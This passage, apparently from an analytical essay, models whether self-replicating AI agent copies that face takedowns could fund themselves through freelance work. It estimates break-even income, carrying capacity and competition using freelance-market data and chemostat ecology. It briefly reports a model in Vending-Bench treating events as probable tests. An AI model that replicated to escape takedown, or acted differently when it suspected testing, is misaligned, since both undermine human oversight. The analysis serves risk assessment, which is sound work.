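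The 2025 results suggest a job price at the low end of the range. Mazeika and colleagues found that Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money, $1,720 in total or $287 per success. Across all seven agent set-ups, the 27 successes were worth $245 on average. The freelancers who supplied the projects had earned an average of $23,364 from 89 jobs on Upwork, or about $262 a job. A price of $250 therefore seems reasonable for an ordinary job, and at that price a $150 attempt has to succeed 60 per cent of the time to break even.

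Newer models may do better on expensive work. The successes of 2025 were mostly audio and image jobs, reports and data collection. In the July 2026 results, the success rate was no lower on jobs that had taken the professional longer; if anything, it was slightly higher. Longer jobs usually cost more, so the average success may now be worth more than $250, but the July report doesn't give the dollar totals needed to check this.

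A copy could raise its success rate by turning down jobs it was likely to fail, but only if it could judge its own work well. The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge, an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center tuned the judge on older models until its verdicts matched those of humans, then applied it to newer models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and only someone who opened the model could tell. The judge ranked the models in the right order, but counting the jobs it accepted as sales would give an income estimate two to three times too high.

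### What an attempt costs

The first runs, in 2025, had a spending limit of $30 a task, according to Scale Labs. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 a task, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The table shows what an accepted job would have to pay to cover costs if every attempt used up the limit.

| Agent | Share accepted | Limit per attempt | Price needed per accepted job |
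|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $947 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $364 |

Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, but its limit was three times as high. If both had reached their limits, Fable 5 would have earned less relative to its costs. The last row uses the July limit, which may not have applied in November.

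The Center set these limits so that not too many runs would reach them, and its report does not give the average cost of a run. Measured costs for shorter tasks are far lower. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that 63 runs of Fable 5.1 on programming tasks cost $75 in total, or $1.19 a run, and that half of the runs took less than 5.4 minutes. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of standard tests. Freelance projects cost more because an agent may work on one for up to 24 hours while a second agent criticises its drafts.

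The criticism improves the results, so additional money can buy better work. A copy that spent $20 per attempt would probably succeed less often than one that spent $150. An estimate that combined the success rate of an expensive run with the cost of a cheap one would show a profit that neither run could make.

Agents in the July runs also had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and, for jobs such as rendering, an A100 graphics processor. A copy would have to rent these as well.

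The price of a given quality of work has been falling. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its predecessor cost $10 and $50 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a better model arrived ten weeks later at a 20 per cent lower price. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Fable 5.1 had already matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 for less money. At the low end, Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent tasks, which is an eightieth of Fable 5.2's input price (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

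Spending on the best available performance has risen, as the increase in the limit from $30 to $150 suggests. A copy gains from falling prices only if buyers still want work of last year's quality at roughly last year's pay. If it has to keep up with the best models, it has to pay their prices. Producing 100 tokens per second on Fable 5.2 around the clock would cost about $346 a day for output alone, compared with the $24 that MiniMax advertises for M2.5. No MiniMax model appears on Scale's leaderboard, so the $24 cannot be combined with any of the success rates above.

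### What the index leaves out

Agents tested on the index do not have to find their own clients. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring, as well as work in teams and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as search-engine optimisation. They also took care to include enough information in the brief and files to do the job, which a freelancer often has to ask for.

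Winning a job costs money whether or not the work succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal costs $2 in tokens and fees and that one proposal in 20 leads to a job. Each job then costs $40 before any work begins. If the marketplace keeps 10 per cent of the price, a copy that spends $150 on the work must succeed about 35 per cent of the time to break even at $600 a job. At $200 a job it cannot break even, because it spends $190 and receives at most $180.

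Data on human freelancers give some idea of how often a copy might be hired. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2,259,060 contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. That is an average of about 46 contracts each, or one every 42 days. Freelancers must have won contracts more often than this while active, since some will have joined late or left early. But the data leave out people who never won a contract, and a new copy would start with none.

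Siddiq and Zhang also found that hiring changed after the release of ChatGPT in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired, and the posted hourly rate became more useful. This makes it slightly easier for an account without reviews to win work if its rate is low. Demand in these categories fell by about 7 per cent, although OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports larger budgets for AI-related projects.

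An agent may also have trouble getting paid. Qu and colleagues point out that it has no identity as a natural person, which makes ordinary banks hard to use. They expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency and on suppliers that accept it. A copy that could take only cryptocurrency would lose every client who pays by other means, unless a person lent it an account, and that person could then cut off its access.

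Copies lose more to late payment when takedowns are common. If a marketplace holds earnings for 14 days and 1 per cent of accounts close each day, copies lose about 13 per cent of their earnings to closures before they can withdraw them. A dispute has much the same effect as a rejected job, but the copy may already have paid for several rounds of revision.

In other ways, the index understates income. Its prices come mostly from the past five years and are not adjusted for inflation. The judges also require work as good as a professional's, whereas a client with $30 to spend on a logo may settle for less. Payments from such clients could cover a copy's costs if those costs were low enough, but an automation rate excludes them.

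### Agents that paid their own bills

Few records exist of agents that paid their own running costs, and some come from people with a product to sell. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) is a promotional page for a platform on which each agent pays for its model and server from a deposit in a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent stops running when the money runs out, unless its owner adds more. It can earn money by selling small automated services, such as looking up cryptocurrency prices, to people or other agents. The promoters claim that many of the platform's agents earn money.

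According to figures published in April 2026, the eight public agents that had spent the most were 37 days old and had spent $51.73 between them, or about 17 cents a day each. The six listed services had received 119 calls at one cent each, earning $1.19 in total. Three of those services belong to agents among the eight, and those agents had taken in 71 cents and spent $18.79.

The deposits can be used to check the income of all eight agents. Each agent's deposits total $15 plus between 0 and 31 cents, and for the three agents with listed services, the excess matches the number of calls to within a cent. If the excess is income, the eight agents earned a total of $1.02, which is 2 per cent of what they spent. They would have needed about 50 times as much income to pay their bills, and more to replace lost copies.

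These agents sold minor services in a small market, and an agent doing $250 jobs might fare much differently. But they had to attract their own customers, which no agent in the Remote Labor Index did. The promoters also estimate that a heavily used agent on an expensive model spends $200 to $2,000 a month, or roughly $7 to $67 a day. The listed services show no revenue close to that.

Qu and colleagues cite a better result, reported by a user named Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, between the $24 running cost and the $32 break-even income in the earlier example. One week is a short record, and people are more likely to publicise a good week than a bad one. Qu and colleagues' summary of the report also includes no costs. They write that it is hard to judge whether agents can support themselves without thorough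 benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together.

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, measures whether a model can run a business at a profit. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reproduces the company's account, in which Fable 5.2 performed poorly. The model placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts, paid 40 per cent more for its stock and had trouble with memory. It also recognised the simulation and treated collapsing suppliers and complaining customers as probable tests, which may explain some of its caution and makes the result hard to interpret. Still, Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, so a high score there does not guarantee competence at buying and bargaining.

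### Jobs needed to break even

The running cost of a copy that pays by the token rises with the number of jobs it attempts, so the break-even condition is easier to apply job by job. Suppose that a copy attempts n jobs a day, spends an amount a on each, and pays f dollars a day in fixed bills such as its server. Then w = nv and c = f + na, and the condition w > c + hP becomes

n(v − a) > f + hP

If v is less than a, every additional job adds to the loss, so the lineage can't survive however many clients it has. Even if v is greater than a, the copy needs enough jobs to cover its server and its eventual replacement.

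Suppose the fixed bills f are $4 a day, close to the €3.27 that Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers cost, and P is $500, to cover set-up, a month of server rent and the first attempts. With the takedown rate still at 1 per cent a day, the right-hand side is $9 a day. The table gives the number of jobs that a copy running on Fable 5.2 would need, with 41.3 per cent of its work accepted.

| Price of a job | Cost of an attempt (a) | Average gain per attempt (v − a) | Jobs needed to break even |
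|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $50 | $53 | one every 6 days |
| $250 | $100 | $3 | three a day |
| $250 | $150 | −$47 | no number is enough |
| $600 | $50 | $198 | one every 22 days |
| $600 | $100 | $148 | one every 16 days |
| $600 | $150 | $98 | one every 11 days |

Even in the most favourable row, the copy needs jobs about twice as often as the average freelancer in Siddiq and Zhang's data. If jobs pay $250 and attempts cost $50, it needs them seven times as often. With the illustrative $40 for proposals and 10 per cent fee added, it would need three jobs a day in that second case and one every 15 days in the most favourable.

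None of these sources measures the takedown rate. If it were 10 per cent a day instead of 1, the right-hand side would be $54, and the most favourable row would require a job every four days.

A copy running on Fable 5.2 with one job every day would have a w of about $100 to $250 before fees and a w* of about $60 to $160. It could be on either side of the threshold, depending mainly on which jobs it completed and how much of the spending limit it used. On the same assumptions, Fable 5 would have earned $40 to $95 a day in July, well below its w* of about $160 if its attempts ran to the spending limit. Manus would have earned about $7 per attempt in October 2025, too little to pay for much compute however many clients it had.

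The agents that had to find customers earned about a third of a cent a day and cost 17 cents a day to run, which put them far below the threshold. On the evidence so far, present self-funding agents are below w*. For the best model, a shortage of paying customers is now at least as big an obstacle as the quality of its work.

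## How crowding caps the population

A shortage of customers gets worse as copies multiply, because they all look for work among the same buyers. A copy that earns far more than its break-even income will keep adding successors, and the added competition lowers income per copy. Growth stops when that income falls to w*. The number of copies at that point is the *carrying capacity*, N*.

### A steady stream of tasks

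Consider one *paid-task niche*, meaning a kind of work with its own flow of buyers and payments, such as small translation jobs. Buyers post A tasks a day. At any moment, R of them are open, and each day a share e of the open tasks disappears because the buyer gives up or a human does the job. If N copies each complete f(R) tasks a day, open work changes at the rate

dR/dt = A − eR − f(R)N

(This f is a rate of work, not the fixed daily bills of the previous section.) A copy completes more tasks when there are more to choose from, up to a limit:

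f(R) = kR/(H + R)

In the formula f(R) = kR/(H + R), R is the amount of open work, k is the most tasks a copy can do in a day, and H is the amount of open work at which it does half that many. The formula has the same shape as Monod's growth curve, but for copies it follows from how they spend their time. A copy first has to find a task, which takes H/(kR) days if doubling the number of open tasks halves the search time. Doing the task then takes 1/k days. Adding the two times and taking the reciprocal gives f(R).

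A copy earns v per task, so its income is v f(R). Births just replace losses when that equals w*, which means that each copy does

f* = w*/v

tasks a day. Setting kR/(H + R) equal to f* and solving for R gives the open work that remains:

R* = H f*/(k − f*)

At that level the tasks that arrive must match the tasks that expire plus the tasks that copies take, so A = eR* + f*N*, and

N* = (A − eR*)/f*

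Because f* = w*/v, N* also equals v(A − eR*)/w*, the total pay that copies collect in a day divided by break-even income. If few tasks expire, this is close to vA/w*, so as a rule of thumb, the population size is the total pay available in a day divided by break-even income.

### The limit in an example

In the earlier examples, a copy costs $24 a day to run, a new copy costs $800, and takedowns remove 1 per cent of copies a day, so w* is $32. This example also assumes that v is $16, buyers post 1,000 tasks a day, and half of the open tasks disappear each day. A copy can do at most 10 tasks a day, and it does 5 when 400 are open. These numbers are illustrative too.

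Before any copies arrive, 2,000 tasks are open. Each of the first copies does 8.3 tasks a day and earns $133 a day. After bills, it has $109 a day left, enough to buy a successor in just over a week. Because successors also use their surplus to buy copies, the population doubles in about 5.5 days.

A copy breaks even when it earns $32 a day, which takes two tasks at $16 each. At that rate there are 400 × 2/8 = 100 open tasks, and 50 of them expire each day. Copies do the other 950 of the 1,000 tasks that buyers post daily, so growth stops at 950/2 = 475 copies. They earn $15,200 a day, of which $11,400 pays their bills and $3,800 replaces the four or five copies that takedowns remove each day.

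The rule of thumb puts N* at 16,000/32 = 500 copies, about 5 per cent too many, because it counts the pay for tasks that expire. The share of tasks that expire is R* divided by the open work in an empty niche, here 100/2,000. The rule is therefore accurate when copies clear nearly all the work, but much less so when they barely survive. If w* were $100, the rule would give 160 copies and the full formula 107.

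At the limit, a copy spends four fifths of its time looking for work while still paying rent on its compute. If it instead paid $2.40 per task and nothing while waiting, it would need only 0.59 tasks a day to cover its replacement, and the same 1,000 daily tasks would support about 1,700 copies. An estimate that uses the right price for compute but the wrong assumption about whether waiting costs money could therefore be off by a factor of three or four.

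### The logistic curve as a shortcut

Textbooks usually describe crowding with the logistic equation, which Pierre Verhulst proposed in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a small population and K is the carrying capacity. Growth per head falls in a straight line from r to zero as the population N rises from zero to K. The equation is easy to use because it has no terms for food or work. In the example, r is 12.7 per cent a day and K is 475.

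| Copies | Open tasks | Income per copy | Growth per day | Growth per day, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,983 | $133 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 717 | $103 | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 297 | $68 | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| 300 | 175 | $49 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 400 | 123 | $38 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 475 | 100 | $32 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 76 | $26 | −0.8% | −3.3% |

The logistic curve and the task model agree at the start and the end because r and K come from the task model. In between, the logistic curve rises too fast. Starting from one copy, it reaches half the limit after 49 days and nine tenths of it after 66, while the task model takes 54 and 98 days. The gap arises because the first hundred copies get most of their work from tasks that would otherwise have expired, while later copies mostly take work from other copies.

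The logistic curve is a reasonable approximation when the population is still small compared with its limit. It also works when income has only a little way to fall before break-even, because a short stretch of the income curve is nearly straight. It is a poor way to infer the limit from a growth record. On a logistic curve, the number of copies added per day peaks when the population is half of K, the limit, so an observer who saw the peak could double the population at that moment to predict the limit. In the task model, the peak comes at about 147 copies, so this method predicts a limit of 294, while the actual limit is 475.

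### A check on simulated economies

No one has observed a population of self-funding agents reach its limit, but simulations can test the arithmetic. *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (Stevenson, 2021) simulated identical agents on a grid of 2,500 cells, each of which regrew one unit of food per round up to a maximum of four. Agents moved to the richest cell they could see, ate, and reproduced if they had enough food and an empty neighbouring cell. An agent needed four units a round to survive in one kind of economy and three in the other.

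The rule of thumb predicts the population limit by dividing the food that regrows by the upkeep of one agent. This gives 2,500/4 = 625 agents if each needs four units and 2,500/3 = 833 if each needs three. Stevenson fitted logistic curves to a hundred runs of each of several economies and found limits between 570 and 591 for the four-unit agents and between 829 and 881 for the three-unit agents. The rule was therefore 6 to 10 per cent too high in the first case and at most 5 per cent too low in the second.

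Stevenson attributed the shortfall to local effects, because agents can't always reach food elsewhere on the grid. This affects four-unit agents more because a cell never holds more than one meal, so they can't save anything for a bad round. One likely reason some populations exceed 833 is that the count includes newborn agents, which do not eat until the next round.

These economies settled at a steady population or fluctuated around one. Where agents bred quickly and used few resources to do so, however, the population overshot its food supply. In one four-unit economy, all 1,000 runs ended in extinction, most within a few hundred rounds. Stevenson examined one of these runs closely and found plenty of food on the grid when the last agents starved, but none within their reach. The logistic curve fitted the early growth of such populations well but could not reproduce the swings.

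Fast breeding causes a population to overshoot its limit when the resource recovers slowly. In Stevenson's grid, an empty cell needs three or four rounds to grow a meal. In the task example, once the niche is crowded, open work adjusts to a change in the number of copies within hours. The population takes weeks to change, so it approaches 475 smoothly. Open work would not recover this way if a flood of poor work made buyers leave for good.

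### When prices fall

The example assumes that pay stays at $16 a task however many copies compete, but real sellers with spare capacity cut their prices. At the 475-copy limit, each copy does two tasks a day and could do ten, so it would gain by offering to work for $10, and its rivals would have to respond.

If this continues until every copy works at its full capacity of 10 tasks a day, a copy breaks even at $3.20 a task, $2.40 for its bills and 80 cents for its replacement. The price has then fallen to a fifth of its original level. The number of copies the work can support now depends on how many more tasks buyers want at the lower price.

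Economists measure this with the *elasticity of demand*, E, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If E is the same at every price, a fivefold fall in price multiplies the number of tasks by 5^E. Buyers then want 1,000 × 5^E tasks a day, and since each copy does 10,

N = 100 × 5^E

| Elasticity E | Tasks a day | Buyers' total spending a day | Copies |
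|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $3,200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2,236 | $7,155 | 224 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $16,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 25,000 | $80,000 | 2,500 |

When E is 1, buyers spend the same amount at any price, so the rule of thumb gives the right answer with the old total of $16,000. When cheap agents push prices down, the total revenue available to them falls if E is below 1 and rises if E is above 1.

Raising the elasticity, E, from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the population by 11. Few other inputs have such a large effect. Doubling the number of tasks roughly doubles the population, and doubling the takedown rate to 2 per cent a day would cut the population in the fixed-price example from 475 copies to about 370. Elasticity has a large effect because it is an exponent, and the effect grows with the size of the price fall. If humans had charged fifty times the agents' break-even price instead of five times,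 elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give about 700 and 250,000 copies. Anyone estimating the population can look up the price of compute, but nobody has measured how buyers respond when the price of a translation falls by 98 per cent.

Buyers also spend their own time on each task, which agents do not reduce. If writing a brief and checking the result takes a buyer 15 minutes, worth $10, the full cost of a task falls from $26 to $13.20, or to about half its original level instead of a fifth. If demand responds to the full cost, the elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 give about 140, 197 and 388 copies. The range narrows from elevenfold to less than threefold, and the high estimates fall most.

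### Wages that fall to running costs

The economist Robin Hanson made a general version of this argument long before anyone built agents on language models. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and, at greater length, *The Age of Em* (2016) consider emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can do the original person's work. A copy of an emulation can do the same job, and making it costs little more than the hardware. As long as the wage exceeds the cost of running an emulation, somebody gains by making another, so the supply of workers grows until the wage falls to about the running cost. Bitcoin miners similarly add machines until the extra profit is gone.

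A common reply is that demand is not fixed. Cheap workers produce more, prices fall, people become richer and want more done, and the workers also buy things. Hanson agreed that total output would soar, and expected that an economy of emulations could double in about a month.

In the task model, growing demand need not raise income per copy. The break-even open work R* does not depend on A, so doubling the posted tasks raises the limit from 475 copies to 975 but leaves income per copy at $32. The cost of running and replacing copies determines that income.

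The exception is demand that keeps growing. If posted tasks increase at a rate of γ per day and the copies keep pace, each copy must earn enough to pay for growth as well as replacement, so its income settles at

w = c + (h + γ)P

If demand doubles every year, γ is about 0.0019 and income is $33.50. If demand doubles every month, income is about $50. For income to stay near the first copies' $133, demand would have to double every five or six days, nearly as fast as the copies can multiply.

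Hanson's argument depends more on competition among the owners of copies. A sole owner maximizing profit would stop at about 147 copies, each earning $84 a day, because each further copy would reduce the others' earnings by more than it earned. The population also grows fastest at this size in the task model, because profit pays for new copies. Competing owners would go past 147, because each gains by adding copies while the others bear most of the loss. A human sponsor who runs a single lineage might therefore keep a smaller population than the model predicts.

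The reply about demand also depends on who does the buying. Copies in a translation niche spend their income on compute, and cloud providers buy few translations from them. Some agents do try to buy human labor, though. In an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Hayden Brown said she had seen clients' agents posting jobs for humans to do what the agents could not. The agents were having little success, but she expected their demand to grow.

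### Fewer small jobs

Freelance marketplaces provide the best available evidence on how A and v change when AI makes digital work cheap. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. The study compared work that software can easily take over with work that depends more on manual skill. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, postings for the automatable work fell by 21 per cent relative to the manual work. Postings for writing fell by 30 per cent, and those for software and web development fell by 21 per cent.

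Later counts suggest that the decline has continued. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites figures from Vollna, a firm that tracks Upwork listings. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 large categories, including writing (32 per cent), IT and networking (27 per cent) and translation (20 per cent). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29 per cent, from 106,485 to 75,268, compared with 19 per cent for the whole market. These figures have no comparison group, so they include every cause of decline.

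Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 and below, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). The $250 job that the previous section used as typical falls within that range.

Pay per job can rise because low-paid work is disappearing. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on nearly 125,000 contracts that the Polish platform Useme settled in the year to September 2026. Copywriting contracts fell by 12 per cent, while the median value of a copywriting job rose by more than 22 per cent. The median rises when the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if no client pays more. A copy that relied on those jobs would have less work even though median pay had risen.

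Total spending has held up better than the number of small jobs, though not everywhere. Upwork's transaction volume fell by about 4 per cent to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Business Net. Fiverr, a rival marketplace, had 2.4 million active buyers in September 2026, down from 3.3 million a year before, while spending per buyer rose by 12.9 per cent to $373. Together, these figures imply that total spending on Fiverr fell by roughly 18 per cent, from about $1,090 million to about $895 million, although IT Business Net takes the rise in spending per buyer as a sign that the money has not vanished.

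Changes to Google search are a cause alongside AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that they are sending Upwork fewer new clients, and that the company had not seen the effect stabilise. Upwork's forecast for the rest of 2026 also assumed faster AI automation and no improvement in the labour market.

Applying the rule of thumb to these totals gives a maximum population. Upwork's $966 million a quarter is about $10.6 million a day, which would support some 330,000 copies at the illustrative break-even income of $32 a day. At $160, the top of the range for a copy running on Fable 5.2 with a job every day, it would support 66,000. Both figures assume that copies win every contract on the platform, satisfy every client and pay no fees. Under the same assumptions, Upwork's AI-related work, at roughly $330 million a year, would support between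 5,700 and 28,000 copies. Actual populations would be smaller by whatever share of the work copies could not win or do.

### Lower pay and more bidders

Crowding among sellers should lower pay for the same work. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production on its marketplace grew by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total earnings therefore rose by about 65 per cent. If this was a movement along a demand curve, the elasticity of demand was about 4.6, which would make the population estimates in the table above look low.

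That reading is wrong, or at least unsupported. Clients may have wanted more AI work in 2026 because the tools had improved or because their competitors were using them, and either would raise the number of contracts at any price. The average contract may also have become smaller, so the price of a given piece of work may not have fallen by 13 per cent. Upwork's release also combined platform data with a survey of 2,400 American knowledge workers, and the company has an interest in its conclusion that human judgement commands a premium.

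A November 2026 report by OpenAI and Upwork separates price from quantity. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates only 1.5 per cent higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. The data run to April 2026, leave out the top 1 per cent of prices and show associations only. The figures suggest that AI-related projects are bigger but pay nearly the same per hour. A bigger project also costs a copy more to attempt, so a 52 per cent larger budget would not give it a 52 per cent larger margin.

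The most careful study of price competition is Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), the study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts mentioned in the previous section. From 201,857 profiles, they kept only those of freelancers who had won a contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. Some types of work are far more exposed to language models than others, so they compared how hiring changed in the more and less exposed types after ChatGPT's release, a method called difference-in-differences.

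Profiles and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted rate became about 1.1 per cent more useful. SmarterArticles reports that, in the most exposed categories, cheaper freelancers won about 3.2 per cent more contracts than expected over the whole period after the release and 7.9 per cent more between mid-2025 and early 2026. The shift is small and still growing, as the falling-price model predicts for the beginning of such a process.

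The study follows only people who were already winning contracts in 2022, so it leaves out everybody who joined later, including any account that an agent runs. For estimating a population of copies, this is a bigger limitation than the study's size. Some of the 7 per cent fall in demand for freelancers in AI-exposed fields could be work that moved to newcomers. Siddiq and Zhang could not check this because they had no data on job posts or bids.

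Bids measure crowding more directly, but the evidence conflicts. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* reports an average of 54 bids per project on Freelancer.com in 2025, up 8 per cent on the year before. Huxiu cites a finding from the same platform that generative AI projects attract 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. However, Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which freelancers established before ChatGPT sent 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids afterwards, while contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. Some of them moved into other kinds of work. The rise and the fall are compatible if newcomers bid more as established freelancers bid less, but the findings come from different periods and perhaps different platforms.

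More bidders also raise the cost of winning a job, an effect the task model leaves out. The previous section supposed that each proposal costs $2 and one in 20 wins, so a copy spends $40 per job won. With 54 equally competitive bidders, it would spend $108. Crowding therefore raises w* as well as lowering income, so N* is lower than the formula gives.

### Clients who do the work themselves

A freelance translator can lose a job to a cheaper seller or to a client who now uses a chatbot, and these two kinds of loss affect a population of copies differently. When clients do their own work, they post fewer tasks, so A falls. If 30 per cent of the tasks in the example disappeared this way, the limit would drop from 475 copies to 325, although each copy at the limit would still earn $32. When other sellers compete for the tasks, A stays the same or rises as prices fall, and the rivals take open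 work or push down v.

The fall in small contracts seems to come mainly from clients doing the work themselves. This would explain the drop in postings, which undercutting among sellers would not. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) offers indirect support. In a sample of more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users, 16.8 per cent of work-related messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation, such as a business owner drafting advertising copy. The figure does not measure how many of those tasks a freelancer would otherwise have done. The rise in AI creative contracts at lower pay looks more like competition among sellers.

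No source counts autonomous agents among those sellers, and as far as anyone has shown, the competitors in all of this evidence are people who use AI. Huxiu cites a Fiverr survey in which the share of the platform's freelancers using AI tools rose from 63 per cent in 2024 to 76 per cent in 2025. People who use AI already put pressure on prices, and copies would have to compete with them.

Clients who can use the same models also limit what a copy can charge. In the example, a task costs $2.40 in compute, and a copy must charge at least $3.20 to cover its own replacement, plus the cost of finding clients. A client with access to the model at the same price would hire the copy only if the time saved were worth the difference. Cheaper compute lowers both figures, so it doesn't necessarily bring the copy more customers. N therefore depends on the elasticity of demand for hired work, which could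 be well below that of demand for translations.

The jobs that clients still post may also be harder. Search Engine Journal reports that listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87 per cent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Upwork recorded a 70 per cent rise in similar jobs over a year. Clients who post these jobs have usually tried a model already and found the result unusable, so a copy running on a similar model might well fail too.

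If clients took over the easiest 30 per cent of tasks and copies succeeded half as often on the rest, v would fall from $16 to $8. Each copy would then need four tasks a day to break even, and the limit would fall from 475 copies to about 142.

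## Which variant survives when several compete

The limit of 475 copies assumes that every seller in the niche has the same skills and costs. In practice, a copy that faces takedowns would compete with agents that companies run openly, with cheaper, less skilled agents, and with altered versions of itself. Ecologists have a rule that when several types live on one resource, the type with the lowest R* survives and the others die out. Here, a type is a group of agents with the same costs, skills and takedown rate, and R* is the amount of open work at which births just replace losses. In the crowding example, copies held open work at this level, which was 100 tasks.

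### Why the lowest R* wins

Suppose copies with an R* of 100 have filled a niche, holding open work at 100 tasks. Then a few agents with an R* of 71 arrive. At 100 open tasks, these agents earn more than they need, so they multiply, take more tasks and push open work below 100. The copies now lose members faster than they can replace them. The new agents keep multiplying until about 71 open tasks remain, and by then the copies are dying out.

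The reverse invasion fails. A few copies of the type that needs 100 open tasks to sustain its population earn too little to replace themselves in a niche with only 71. The two types also cannot coexist at steady population sizes, because each requires a different number of open tasks.

This leaves the possibility that both persist with numbers that never settle. The mathematician Vito Volterra dealt with it in 1928 for the simplest kind of growth, in which a type's growth rate rises in a straight line with the resource R. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, review his model. If type 1 grows at the rate γ1(R − R1*) and type 2 at γ2(R − R2*), dividing each rate by its γ and subtracting gives

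(growth of type 1)/γ1 − (growth of type 2)/γ2 = R2* − R1*

The right-hand side no longer depends on R. If type 1 has the lower R*, the right-hand side is a positive constant, so type 1 gains on type 2 at a fixed rate no matter how the resource level changes. Type 1 cannot grow forever on a limited resource, so type 2 must shrink toward zero.

Growth in a chemostat follows Monod's curve rather than a straight line. Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman proved the rule for that case in 1977, for any number of species living on one nutrient in a well-mixed vessel with a constant supply and the same outflow rate for all. Hsu extended it in 1978 to species with different loss rates. Copies need this version because their loss rates can differ. In the crowding example, a copy facing takedowns has a loss rate of 4 per cent a day, and a copy facing none has 3 per cent. The task model has the same form as Hsu's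 equations, with v/P in place of the yield and c/P + h as the loss rate. Armstrong and McGehee showed that in a basic chemostat the rule holds whatever the exact curve, as long as growth rises with the nutrient.

Volterra's model assumes that competitors affect one another only through the resource, that the surroundings are the same everywhere, that the resource is uniform in quality, and that nothing changes over time except as a result of the competition. It also ignores differences of age or condition within a population. Paid work might depart from these assumptions because tasks vary in price and difficulty, buyers are scattered over many platforms, and demand rises and falls. Some of these departures let a second variant survive.

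### Tests with bacteria and algae

Hansen and Hubbell tested the rule in 1980 with bacteria that needed the amino acid tryptophan. They grew each strain alone, measured its maximum growth rate and its half-saturation constant K, and calculated its R* for the planned outflow before putting two strains in the same chemostat. In one experiment, *E. coli* outcompeted *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* even though its maximum growth rate was lower, at 0.81 per hour against 0.91. The K of *E. coli* was about a hundred times smaller, which gave it an R* of 0.24 micrograms per litre, against 22 for *P. aeruginosa*.

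Another contest paired two strains of *E. coli* with the same K but different maximum growth rates, 0.68 and 0.96 per hour, and the faster-growing strain won. Hansen and Hubbell then repeated it with a small dose of an antibiotic that slowed the faster strain until the two values of R* were almost equal. Both strains persisted. This is stronger evidence than the two victories, because the prediction was that neither strain would win.

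Jost, Drake and colleagues (1973), in *Interactions of Tetrahymena pyriformis, Escherichia coli, Azotobacter vinelandii, and Glucose*, saw one bacterium displace the other at every flow rate they tried in a chemostat fed with glucose. The winner can also change with temperature. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes two algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*, competing for silicate at 8 to 24°C. *Asterionella* won below 20°C and *Synedra* won above it, as predicted from measurements of how each alga grew on silicate.

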